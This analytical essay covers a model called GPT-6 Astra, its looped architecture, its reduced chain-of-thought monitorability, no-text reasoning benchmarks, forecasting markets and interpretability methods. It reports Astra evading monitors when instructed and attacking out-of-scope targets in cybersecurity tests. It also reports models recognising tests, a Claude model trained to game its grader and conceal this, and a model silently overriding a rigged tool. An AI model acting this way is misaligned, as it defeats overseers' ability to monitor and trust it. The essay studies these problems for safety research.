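The reply implies that Astra runs through at most twice as many layers as GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but GPT-3 had 96. If GPT-4 had 120, which is a guess, Astra runs through at most 240 layers and, at five steps per layer, takes at most 1,200 steps before each token. To take 10,000 steps in one pass, Astra would need 2,000 layers, which would mean GPT-4 had at least 1,000.

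The reply is less informative about the change from Sol to Astra. "Within a factor of two" of GPT-4's depth means anything from half to double, so Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol, the model it followed. Outsiders also have no direct evidence for the reply's figure, as *What is neuralese?* points out.

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra's decrease in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring. It could extend its monitoring of written reasoning, add methods that read a model's internal numbers, or get models to write out more of what they are doing.

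### How much harder is Astra to monitor?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main test. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a yes-or-no question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI then compares the monitor's verdicts with the known facts. The score is the monitor's accuracy on cases where the correct verdict is yes, multiplied by its accuracy on cases where the correct verdict is no, so a monitor that gets 80% of the first group and 90% of the second right scores 0.72.

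A monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. A monitor given only the actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. A monitor given both the reasoning and the actions did worse on Astra at most lengths, so the clearer actions did not make up for the less informative reasoning.

OpenAI attributes most of the fall to brevity. Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. But in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much.

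OpenAI also ran tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and Astra succeeded more often than Sol. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought. One critic thinks this is too reassuring, because a chain of thought could help a model carry out a plan without revealing it, just as a notebook full of train times could help someone plan a revolution.

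UK AISI tested Astra before release and found that people can generally still understand its raw reasoning. Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol, with more unclear phrases. AISI did not test whether Astra can evade monitors in practice and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The lower count could also mean that the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the monitor had access to actions as well as reasoning, but the possibility makes the improvement harder to measure.

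### Two tests of what Astra can do without writing

If evasion is mainly possible on tasks that need no written reasoning, the no-text time horizon shows how large those tasks can be. AISI measured this horizon with competition maths problems. In the results OpenAI published, it is 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. (A Chinese news report had put Astra's at about 40 minutes.) The rise from Sol to Astra is 8.6-fold, or about 3.1 doublings. At the rate Ward and colleagues found in *Think Fast*, one doubling every 373 days, that rise would have taken more than three years.

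A commentator who judged by Astra's general capabilities would have expected 5 to 9 minutes. The measured figure is three to six times that, so general capabilities alone don't explain it. The figure may also be inflated, as AISI warns that some test questions may have leaked into Astra's training data. If so, Astra could have reproduced memorized answers that it appeared to work out. AISI had little time to run the tests, and its published chart omits Claude and Gemini, so it doesn't show whether other developers' models have made a similar jump.

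*Think Fast* is a different test that covers many subjects besides maths. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reran 37 of its benchmarks on Astra and found that many were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. With so few hard questions left, the usual calculation gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval that had no meaningful upper bound.

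The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the estimate down to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of about 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's score hardly varied, the estimate was 9.2 minutes.

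*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* assumes that Astra would score zero on tasks of two hours or more. A reader objected in the comments that nobody knows whether it would. Given the existing data, the reader would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. This is a good objection to the upper end of the range but not to the lower end, because the assumed zeros pull the estimate down.

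The agreement between the two tests is therefore weaker than it looks. The team's median would be 39 minutes with three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, and 16 minutes with twenty. Many possible results, including AISI's 30.9 minutes, fall within that range.

The scores on individual benchmarks need no imaginary data, and they show a large but uneven improvement:

| Benchmark, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
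|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number grids | 3% | 15% |

Another outside test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, used questions in which each step depends on the previous step's answer. Sol was bad at all of the problems selected as examples. Astra was good at some, passable at others and bad at the rest.

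These results count against the trend-based forecasts. Starting from 3 minutes on 1 May 2026, a doubling time of 373 days gives 3.8 minutes by Astra's release, and even 167 days, the fastest rate in the interval, gives only 5.0. Ward and colleagues' central projection was about 7 minutes by 2028, and even the low end of Astra's range passed that about 16 months early. The miss is less certain than it appears from the central figures, because GPT-5.5's interval reached 62 minutes and overlaps with Astra's, so some of the apparent jump could be an error in the starting point. Astra almost certainly improved on GPT-5.5, though. The two took largely the same benchmarks, and Astra scored at least as well on 33 of the 37 and averaged 19.5 percentage points higher overall.

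### Did looping cause the fall?

OpenAI's explanation is that Astra became harder to monitor because of a jump in intelligence. Tomek Korbak, who was investigating the question at OpenAI, gave this explanation and ruled out both architectural changes and training that directly rewarded or penalised the content of the chain of thought.

The evidence in the system card mostly concerns controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as an instruction to write it only in lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to omit revealing information from its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the difference. It found that controllability had risen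 along with no-text ability, and Korbak said the two had been strongly correlated across a few generations of models.

That correlation would also appear if looping were partly responsible. If looping helps a model do more without writing, and a model that needs its text less is freer to control what the text contains, then looping would raise both controllability and no-text ability. The correlation in earlier generations does support OpenAI's case, provided those models did not loop.

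Critics have two main reasons to suspect that something other than general capability contributed. First, the change was much larger than they expected from earlier models. Second, reinforcement learning made Astra more able to control its reasoning, whereas OpenAI researchers had reported in March 2026 that it made models less able to. General capability does not explain this reversal, even if a smarter model might be better at everything.

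The critics also suspect causes other than looping. Recent training data probably contain many discussions of how AI companies read chains of thought, and a model could learn from these that its reasoning is being read. Training could also shape the reasoning indirectly or by accident. Anthropic has acknowledged accidentally training on some of its models' chains of thought, and Claude models controlled their reasoning better than OpenAI's models did until Astra caught up. High controllability is therefore poor evidence of looping on its own.

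Pachocki's essay, published around the release, partly supports this view. Pachocki listed greater no-text ability and a growing skill at manipulating reasoning, which both fit the capability explanation. But Pachocki also wrote that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning it tries to leave unsupervised. This blurring results from how the company trains and uses its models.

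An experiment in the rerun of *Think Fast* suggests that depth is not the only limit on hidden reasoning. When the team added 500 meaningless counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question, Astra's score on competition maths rose by 12.4 points from 77.1%. Like a longer question, such tokens add parallel computation but hardly any serial depth. Astra can evidently use extra computation of either kind, though the experiment does not show how much it gained from its loops.

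To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train two versions of Astra in the same way, one with loops and one without, and compare how easy they are to monitor. The system card states how confident the company is but does not include such a comparison. Greater capability very likely explains much of the fall, since Astra improved so much at so many things, but the public evidence does not rule out a contribution from looping or the training methods.

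In either case, a correct forecast about architecture would not have been enough to predict the fall in monitorability. A model that learns to write much less keeps the same depth on the measure that Sheffield and colleagues use.

### Which forecasts came true?

The table compares Astra with the conditions in the earlier questions, assuming that the leak and Pachocki's statement about depth are accurate.

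| Forecast | What has to happen | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, latent-space market | The best model reuses its weights on an internal vector at least once | Probably, if it counts as the best model |
| Manifold, at least one leading model uses neuralese | Internal numbers can loop "an arbitrary number of times" | Probably not |
| Manifold, neuralese by the end of 2030 | People cannot follow the model's thinking | No |
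| Metaculus, first public release | A public model uses neuralese recurrence | Probably not |
| Roger's market | Early transformative AI takes over 100,000 unreadable steps, or otherwise does not rely on text | No, and the milestone has not arrived |
| AI 2027 | A leading company adopts neuralese recurrence and memory in March 2027 | No |

The latent-space market is the closest to resolving "yes". Its original description excludes a model that "merely manipulates latent space within a single forward pass", which could exclude Astra because its loops would take place inside a pass. But the creator later ruled that recurrence blocks count, which removes most of the doubt. For a "yes", the creator must also judge Astra to be the best model.

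Astra probably does not qualify under the stricter Manifold market. A small, fixed number of loops is not "an arbitrary number", and the definition is evidently meant to capture models that can reason at length without text. But a lenient judge could rule that Astra qualifies, for two reasons. One of the qualifying examples in the rules is a model that writes tokens and has a connection feeding its internal numbers back into earlier layers, which, read literally, could describe any looped model. The definition also depends on what the architecture allows, and OpenAI might be able to run Astra's loops more times than it currently does.

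Astra clearly falls short of the limits that were set at thousands of serial steps. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets its limit at 10,000, about eight times the 1,200 that Astra would take if GPT-4 had 120 layers. Roger's limit is 100,000. Pachocki's figure presumably describes a single pass, so it doesn't rule out that Astra also passes internal numbers from one token to the next, which could create much longer chains. This is unlikely, because Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, denied that the company was using neuralese models.

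Roger's question also depends on AI that speeds up research about thirtyfold. OpenAI says Astra does not reach even the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the question remains open whatever Astra's architecture is.

A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a "yes" is 1 and a "no" is 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If Astra counts in the latent-space market, all three of its dates resolve to "yes":

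| Deadline | Price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 39% | 0.61² = 0.37 |
| 1 January 2028 | 57% | 0.43² = 0.18 |
| 1 January 2029 | 65% | 0.35² = 0.12 |

The average score is about 0.23, slightly better than always answering 50%. One event would settle all three questions, so they amount to a single test, which is too little to judge a group of forecasters. The stricter market's 38% for the start of 2027 would score 0.14 if the answer is "no".

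Traders had given the two markets almost the same chance for the start of 2027, but Astra shows how a model can meet one condition without meeting the other.

Whether Astra tests the Metaculus forecasts depends on whether it counts as neuralese recurrence. Astra came out 15 days before the lower quartile of the August 2025 forecast, 18 September 2026. By October 2025, 46 people had answered and the lower quartile had moved to 21 October 2026, according to a copy of the forecast shown alongside another question (exmateriae, 2025). If Astra counts, it came well before the median dates of June and September 2027, and both forecasts had given slightly less than a 25% chance of neuralese recurrence by its release. If it does not count, those median dates are still in the future.

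### AI 2027 and the experts who changed their minds

*AI 2027* has its fictional company adopt neuralese in March 2027, about six months after Astra appeared. The AI in the story then no longer has to pass its thoughts on as text, but a model with a few extra loops still does. This difference undercuts some readers' conclusion that reality was ahead of the scenario. March 2027 has not arrived, so the scenario's date could still prove right, too early or too late.

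The scenario also described an alternative in which models keep reasoning in English but the text stops revealing what matters. Astra's drop in monitorability is a small step in that direction, if OpenAI is right that architecture had little to do with the drop.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, was among those who first thought events had made the scenario outdated. Larsen called the news very bad if true. Larsen had assumed that if powerful AI came soon, it would probably be misaligned, but its written reasoning would give people plenty of evidence of the misalignment and make a sensible response more likely. If the reasoning were hidden, investigators would have to rely on the AI's actions and its own account of its thoughts.

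After Pachocki stated the depth, Larsen called it "great news" that the architecture was less bad than expected and seemed to add only a little opaque serial depth. Larsen still urged companies not to go further until they had much better tools for alignment and for reading models' internal numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for the statement but was still worried about the direction and asked for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

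How much each person revised their view depended on what had alarmed them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research initially said that Astra might be the worst development for AI safety to date. But Greenblatt had already inferred from the article that the amount of looping was limited, and was mainly concerned that developers would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. Pachocki's figure does little to reduce that concern, because it applies only to OpenAI's present models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took a similar position afterwards, saying that a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers was not very worrying, but that a gradual increase to many loops would be.

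One researcher, who posts as xuan, argued from the start that others were overreacting. Xuan pointed out that looped transformers had existed for years and that a few loops do much the same as a few more layers. Xuan said more alarm would be justified if there were evidence that Astra does the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token. Pachocki put the depth far below that. Xuan named this threshold in advance, which made the judgement easier to check than those of most other commentators, who did not say how much looping they assumed.

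### What has happened since

None of the market creators is known to have ruled on Astra. The first deadline in both the latent-space market and the market on at least one leading model is 1 January 2027, when each creator will have to resolve that date to "yes" or "no". The creator of the latent-space market will have to judge an architecture that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.

Looping has meanwhile spread a little among the open models in Raschka's gallery, but the known examples repeat layers only two or three times.

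On 28 September, UK AISI published a study of Astra's conduct in simulated cybersecurity tests, which also shows what people can still learn from its written reasoning. In the results AISI had shared for the system card, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce such attacks, Astra discussed the limits of its assignment in its chain of thought every time.

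The reasoning also showed that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. This matters for interpreting the attacks, because a model that attacks only when it correctly believes nothing is real is less dangerous than one that would attack regardless. The text did not show how far the suspicion influenced Astra's actions, so AISI began further experiments to find out.

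## How tractable is it to make AI systems readable?

Written reasoning leaves some questions open, as it did with Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation. To answer them, researchers can try to read a model's internal numbers, build models with simpler insides, or keep as much of the reasoning as possible in text. Forecasters mostly use tractability ratings to express how far each approach could get.

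### What goes into a rating

A tractability rating combines how difficult a problem is, how much effort people already put into it, and how much time is available. Suppose two problems are equally difficult, but one receives $5 million a year in research funding and the other $100 million. Another $5 million a year would double the effort on the first but add only 5% to the second, so the first gets a higher rating. A problem that needs a five-year experiment would get a low rating for a two-year grant, even if the experiment were almost certain to succeed.

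Anyone forecasting whether people will be able to read frontier models in 2030 should treat these cases differently. A problem rated low because it already has plenty of funding may well be close to a solution.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, to ask experts whether spending an extra $10 million on a problem over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Experts answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A separate question, on the same scale, asked whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

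The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. They could choose from 105 research areas and rated only those they knew. These are the scores for the areas closest to readability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | People who rated tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7 |
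| Changing pre-training to improve interpretability | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5 |
| Mechanistic understanding of models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Building verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6 |

With so few raters, one person can change the ranking. If one of the six people who rated feature and circuit analysis had answered 5 instead of 1, its score would have risen from 3.17 to 3.83, above all but two of the others.

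The amount of disagreement is more informative than the small differences between averages. O'Brien and colleagues report a variance of 0.33 for applying interpretability methods. With seven raters and an average of 4, the answers must have been one 3, five 4s and one 5. For feature and circuit analysis, which means taking a model apart piece by piece, the variance was 2.17. Answers of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 would produce that variance. The experts disagreed more about architectures than about anything else in the survey. They broadly agreed that money would help people use existing methods, but disagreed about whether it would help people understand models in full or build better ones.

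Even a score of 5 means only that a rater strongly expects measurable advances, which could still leave most of a model's computation unreadable. The ratings are also nearly two years old and predate the main results on reading existing models and building readable ones.

### Translating internal numbers into text

The vector inside a model at any moment mixes many concepts. For several years the main tool for separating them was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into "features" from a long fixed list. People or other models then have to work out what each feature means. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case those features covered about 3%.

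Anthropic's newer method has no fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models to turn a vector into English and back again:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers copy its vector from one layer at one token.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this vector in place of a word and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
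3. A third, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original vector.
4. A program measures how far apart the two vectors are. It rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to close matches and trains the reconstructor to make better ones.

The team scores the reconstructions by the share of the variation between vectors that they capture. Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. If the average squared error is 1.0 for that guess and 0.39 for the reconstructions, the score is 0.61. The paper's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

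This training doesn't reward explanations for being true or readable, so the verbaliser could in principle develop a private code. To start it off in English, the team trained it on about half a million guesses by Claude Opus 4.5 about what a model might be thinking at the end of a passage. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

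### Are the translations true?

Some claims in an explanation are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes in the explanations and distrust single details.

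Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool on a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence the answer, also found a feature for "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the question.

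The team also tested whether editing an explanation would change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The team rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions to vectors, and added the difference to the model's own vector. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the explanation captured a real plan, although the failures show that the explanation missed part of it.

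The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it expected the grader to score them higher. A second model had to find the motive behind such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without seeing the training data, the second model succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them.

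The translations greatly improved the success rate in relative terms, but it remained low. If ten audits were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72–80%, compared with at most 26% without the translations. The investigators would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right. They would also have to read the right layer, because the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

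Anthropic already uses the method on its own models, mainly to check whether they suspect they are being tested without saying so. The explanations showed such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell, as expected, when researchers made the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, because they sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation of even one token showed suspicion.

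The compute required limits how widely anyone can apply this. Training on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 1.5 days on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours, which is a small amount of compute for a large company. Using it is the bigger problem. Each vector needs about 500 tokens of explanation, so a 10,000-token transcript would need 5 million, and the team considers longer transcripts impractical to read in full.

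### How the critics tested them

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial guesses. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way, and another for which they told Claude to make every guess false. The second had almost the same reconstruction score as the first (0.68, against 0.70), even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that the explanations are true.

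The normal version did badly too. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible after reconstruction training, down from 21% before. One likely reason is that a description of the very last word provides most of what the reconstruction needs, so the rest of the explanation can be almost anything. Training did remove irrelevant material. A sentence about destroying Carthage that was added to every guess disappeared within 100 steps. The tests used one small, dated model, and Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. The exact percentages therefore probably don't carry over, but the separation between score and truth might.

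Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released autoencoder by turning competing explanations into vectors and checking which came closest to the real vector. The verbaliser's own explanation beat explanations of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy with one false claim inserted, it won only 60.2% of the time in 35 trials. With a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which never requires the verbaliser to rule anything out. The result matters for oversight because an investigator often has to choose between two accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether a model deleted a file by accident.

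Some of these faults look fixable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) fed vectors from 28 layers instead of one to the verbaliser, along with a summary of earlier positions. At the end of training, they briefly rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The new version did better on most of their tests and made substantially fewer false claims. When they rewarded truth throughout training, however, the explanations became vague.

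On one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the explanations did not improve after the first 100 steps of training, whatever the design. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. Whenever the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. The explanations had to identify the mistakes that the mark had caused. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a vector may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, translations will be more useful for finding out what a model is thinking about than why it acted.

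### Building models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to understand. In an ordinary model, every neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained so that most of the weights are exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. If 1,000 neurons feed another 1,000, there are a million possible connections. Keeping one in a thousand leaves an average of one per neuron, which a person can follow.

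The researchers then chose simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in computer code, and removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuit was often small enough to draw in full on a whiteboard, and its parts frequently matched concepts that people already have. A circuit also shows how the model computes with these concepts, while a list of features only identifies some of the concepts in the model.

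According to the abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, making a model's weights sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models improve the trade-off. In a post with the same title, a member of the research team calls such models extremely expensive to train and run, and considers it unlikely that anyone will ever pre-train a frontier model this way. This is strong evidence against early adoption because it comes from someone with good reason to be hopeful about the method. It is also consistent with Raschka's gallery, which includes no models that are interpretable by design.

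OpenAI's team also links a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges" at every layer, which convert the numbers in one model into the numbers in the other. People could then study the sparse model as a stand-in for the ordinary one. The results are preliminary. If bridges worked on large models, developers could keep their efficient designs in products and use the less efficient sparse models only for research.

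A stand-in is useful only if it works the same way as the original, and even the circuits in purely sparse models may fail this test. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results, then presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the whole model computes. A small circuit can solve a task by itself while the whole model solves it another way. A later paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, partly addresses the narrowness of single tasks by using a language model to explain individual weights across all of the sparse model's training data.

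Progress here should raise the estimated probability that people will completely understand small models, but hardly change the probability that frontier models will be interpretable by design, at least until interpretable designs sacrifice much less capability.

### What keeping the reasoning in text would cost

Developers can keep models reasoning in text without a scientific breakthrough, since they only have to continue what they already do. The difficulty is mostly whether they will accept the drawbacks.

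The public commitments are loose, and none of the three described here rules out a particular design. According to Frontier Voices, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in October 2025 that the company leaves parts of its models' reasoning free from supervision. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could teach it to leave the rest of its reasoning out of what it writes. OpenAI later said it would stop scaling if monitoring became too weak, but it set no threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on architecture applies only when all else is equal.

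By leaving the reasoning unsupervised, OpenAI gives up a direct way to train bad ideas out of its models. It also shows ChatGPT users a summary instead of the full text, because their feedback on the full text would indirectly supervise the reasoning.

The experiments with small models give a rough estimate of how much more compute developers need if they avoid opaque architectures. In *SMELT*, looping cut the training compute of mixture-of-experts models by 6.8–18.0%, so a developer who doesn't loop needs about 7–22% more to reach the same quality. Wang and colleagues found that passing vectors along with the text helped as much as about 50% more training text, but took 28% more computation. A developer who does without it therefore needs 1.5 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.17 times as much compute. Avoiding either technique would add between $70 million and $220 million to the cost of a $1 billion training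 run.

These sums are large, but a leading company could afford to pay them for safety, particularly if its competitors did too. The estimate would be far too low if hidden reasoning gave large models abilities that they could not get from more compute. It may also be too high, because a developer can run layers twice and still have a model that writes out most of its thinking.

The main objection is that a company could accept all these drawbacks and still lose the information, because a model can write less, as Astra does, under any rule about architecture.

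### Would latent reasoning be unreadable?

If developers adopted a latent chain of thought, people might still be able to decode its vectors. One simple method is to pass a vector through the model's output layer, which normally chooses the next token, and see which tokens are most likely. This works best if the vectors stay close to words.

Two results suggest that not every design with internal feedback is unreadable. Researchers could read Coconut's vectors as a choice between possible next steps, and DiffusionGemma needed only a few likely tokens per position to carry its work from one step to the next. But Coconut was a very small model solving puzzles with a known set of possible steps, and DiffusionGemma was trained on drafts of ordinary text. If a large model learned to think in vectors through reinforcement learning, its training would do less to keep those vectors close to words.

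Translation into full sentences might reveal more than a list of likely tokens. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer competition maths problems without written working, and translated the vector just before the answer into an explanation. A judge looked for a plausible technique in the explanation, such as a formula for the roots of a polynomial. The explanations mentioned such a technique increasingly often early in training, then less often as training continued, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The test is lenient, because a technique can suit the problem without being the one the model used. The rigged calculator is better evidence that people can sometimes read a hidden step, because a separate method confirmed the result.

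A chain of 1,000 latent vectors would be much harder to read than a single step. Translating every vector would take about 500,000 tokens per answer. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring vectors before translating them. Averaging in groups of 16 would reduce the same chain to 63 explanations, or about 31,500 tokens. Averaging helped to reveal that a model had made something up, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mostly at one position. Averaging might therefore preserve a long plan but lose a single decisive step.

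Investigators also have less text to check the translations against. They now catch false claims by comparing them with the text the model has read or written, but at step 700 of a latent chain, the nearest text is the original question. The verbaliser's training also begins with guesses based on text, and nobody could write such a guess for a vector in the middle of a latent chain without already knowing what the vector means.

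If developers adopted a latent chain of thought, readability, which they now get with almost no effort, would therefore probably take ongoing work, with less certain results. The change should be much smaller for a model that repeats a few layers and then writes a token, as Astra reportedly does.

### Dated targets, set against results

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic a goal for 2027: that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (by 2030 to 2035) interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for a patient.

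The two dates are not directly comparable, because one is a goal and the other is a bet. A company may set a goal it expects to miss, because an ambitious goal gets people to work harder, whereas a bet is supposed to reflect what someone believes. It would also be hard to tell whether the 2027 goal had been met. "By 2027" could mean 1 January, which is less than a month away, or the end of the year, and the essay does not define "reliably" or "most".

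The results from 2026 fall well short of this goal on any ordinary reading of it. The method finds a planted motive in 12–15% of audits, which is not yet reliable, and it was tested on one kind of problem in one fairly weak model. Success by the end of 2027 is possible, since researchers could combine several methods and AI research can advance a lot in a year. But it would require a much larger improvement than Bazzani and Mossing achieved in the six months after the method appeared.

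Amodei also expected AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. If those systems arrive in 2027 and the reliable scan arrives in 2030–2035, developers will have them for three to eight years before they can examine them properly, unless AI speeds up the research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns policymakers about the same gap. The time left is the least favourable part of the tractability estimate, because a problem that would be quite tractable over fifteen years may be barely tractable over two.

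Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made toward that goal. Sparse autoencoders still left large, persistent errors, and most methods struggled with long reasoning and agents. The team also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for the frontier.

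The team now picks practical tasks where success can be measured, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a model. In one of its examples, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the model fully, and the simple calculation worked better than sparse autoencoders.

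By this more modest standard, interpretability research did well in 2026. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find that faulty training data was causing a model to answer English questions in Russian, and they improved the odds of success in a hidden-goal audit about fivefold. The standard is also easier to meet because the team says it wants its work to pay off within about ten years but sets no date for any particular result.

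### How reliable does it have to be?

Optimists emphasise the speed of progress. Amodei points out that within a year researchers went from being unable to trace a model's reasoning to tracing some of it, and argues that every advance helps even if the final goal is distant. The translations support this view, since they appeared a year after his essay and let people read internal states without first building a dictionary of features.

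Many sceptics accept that progress but dispute what it can lead to. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* challenges the view, which its author once held, that the field offers a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. A tool that often produces useful leads can still miss a model that hides its plans well. In the discussion under *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, another long-standing sceptic called the Google DeepMind team's disappointment entirely foreseeable and blamed the field for following one approach for too long.

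The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different uses in mind. A translation that gets the theme right 64% of the time can help an investigator with a suspicious transcript, as long as there is another way to check it, but it can't help a company certify that a model has no hidden goals. The evidence so far supports a fairly high tractability estimate for the investigator's problem and a low one for the company's, and a single rating for "interpretability" averages the two.

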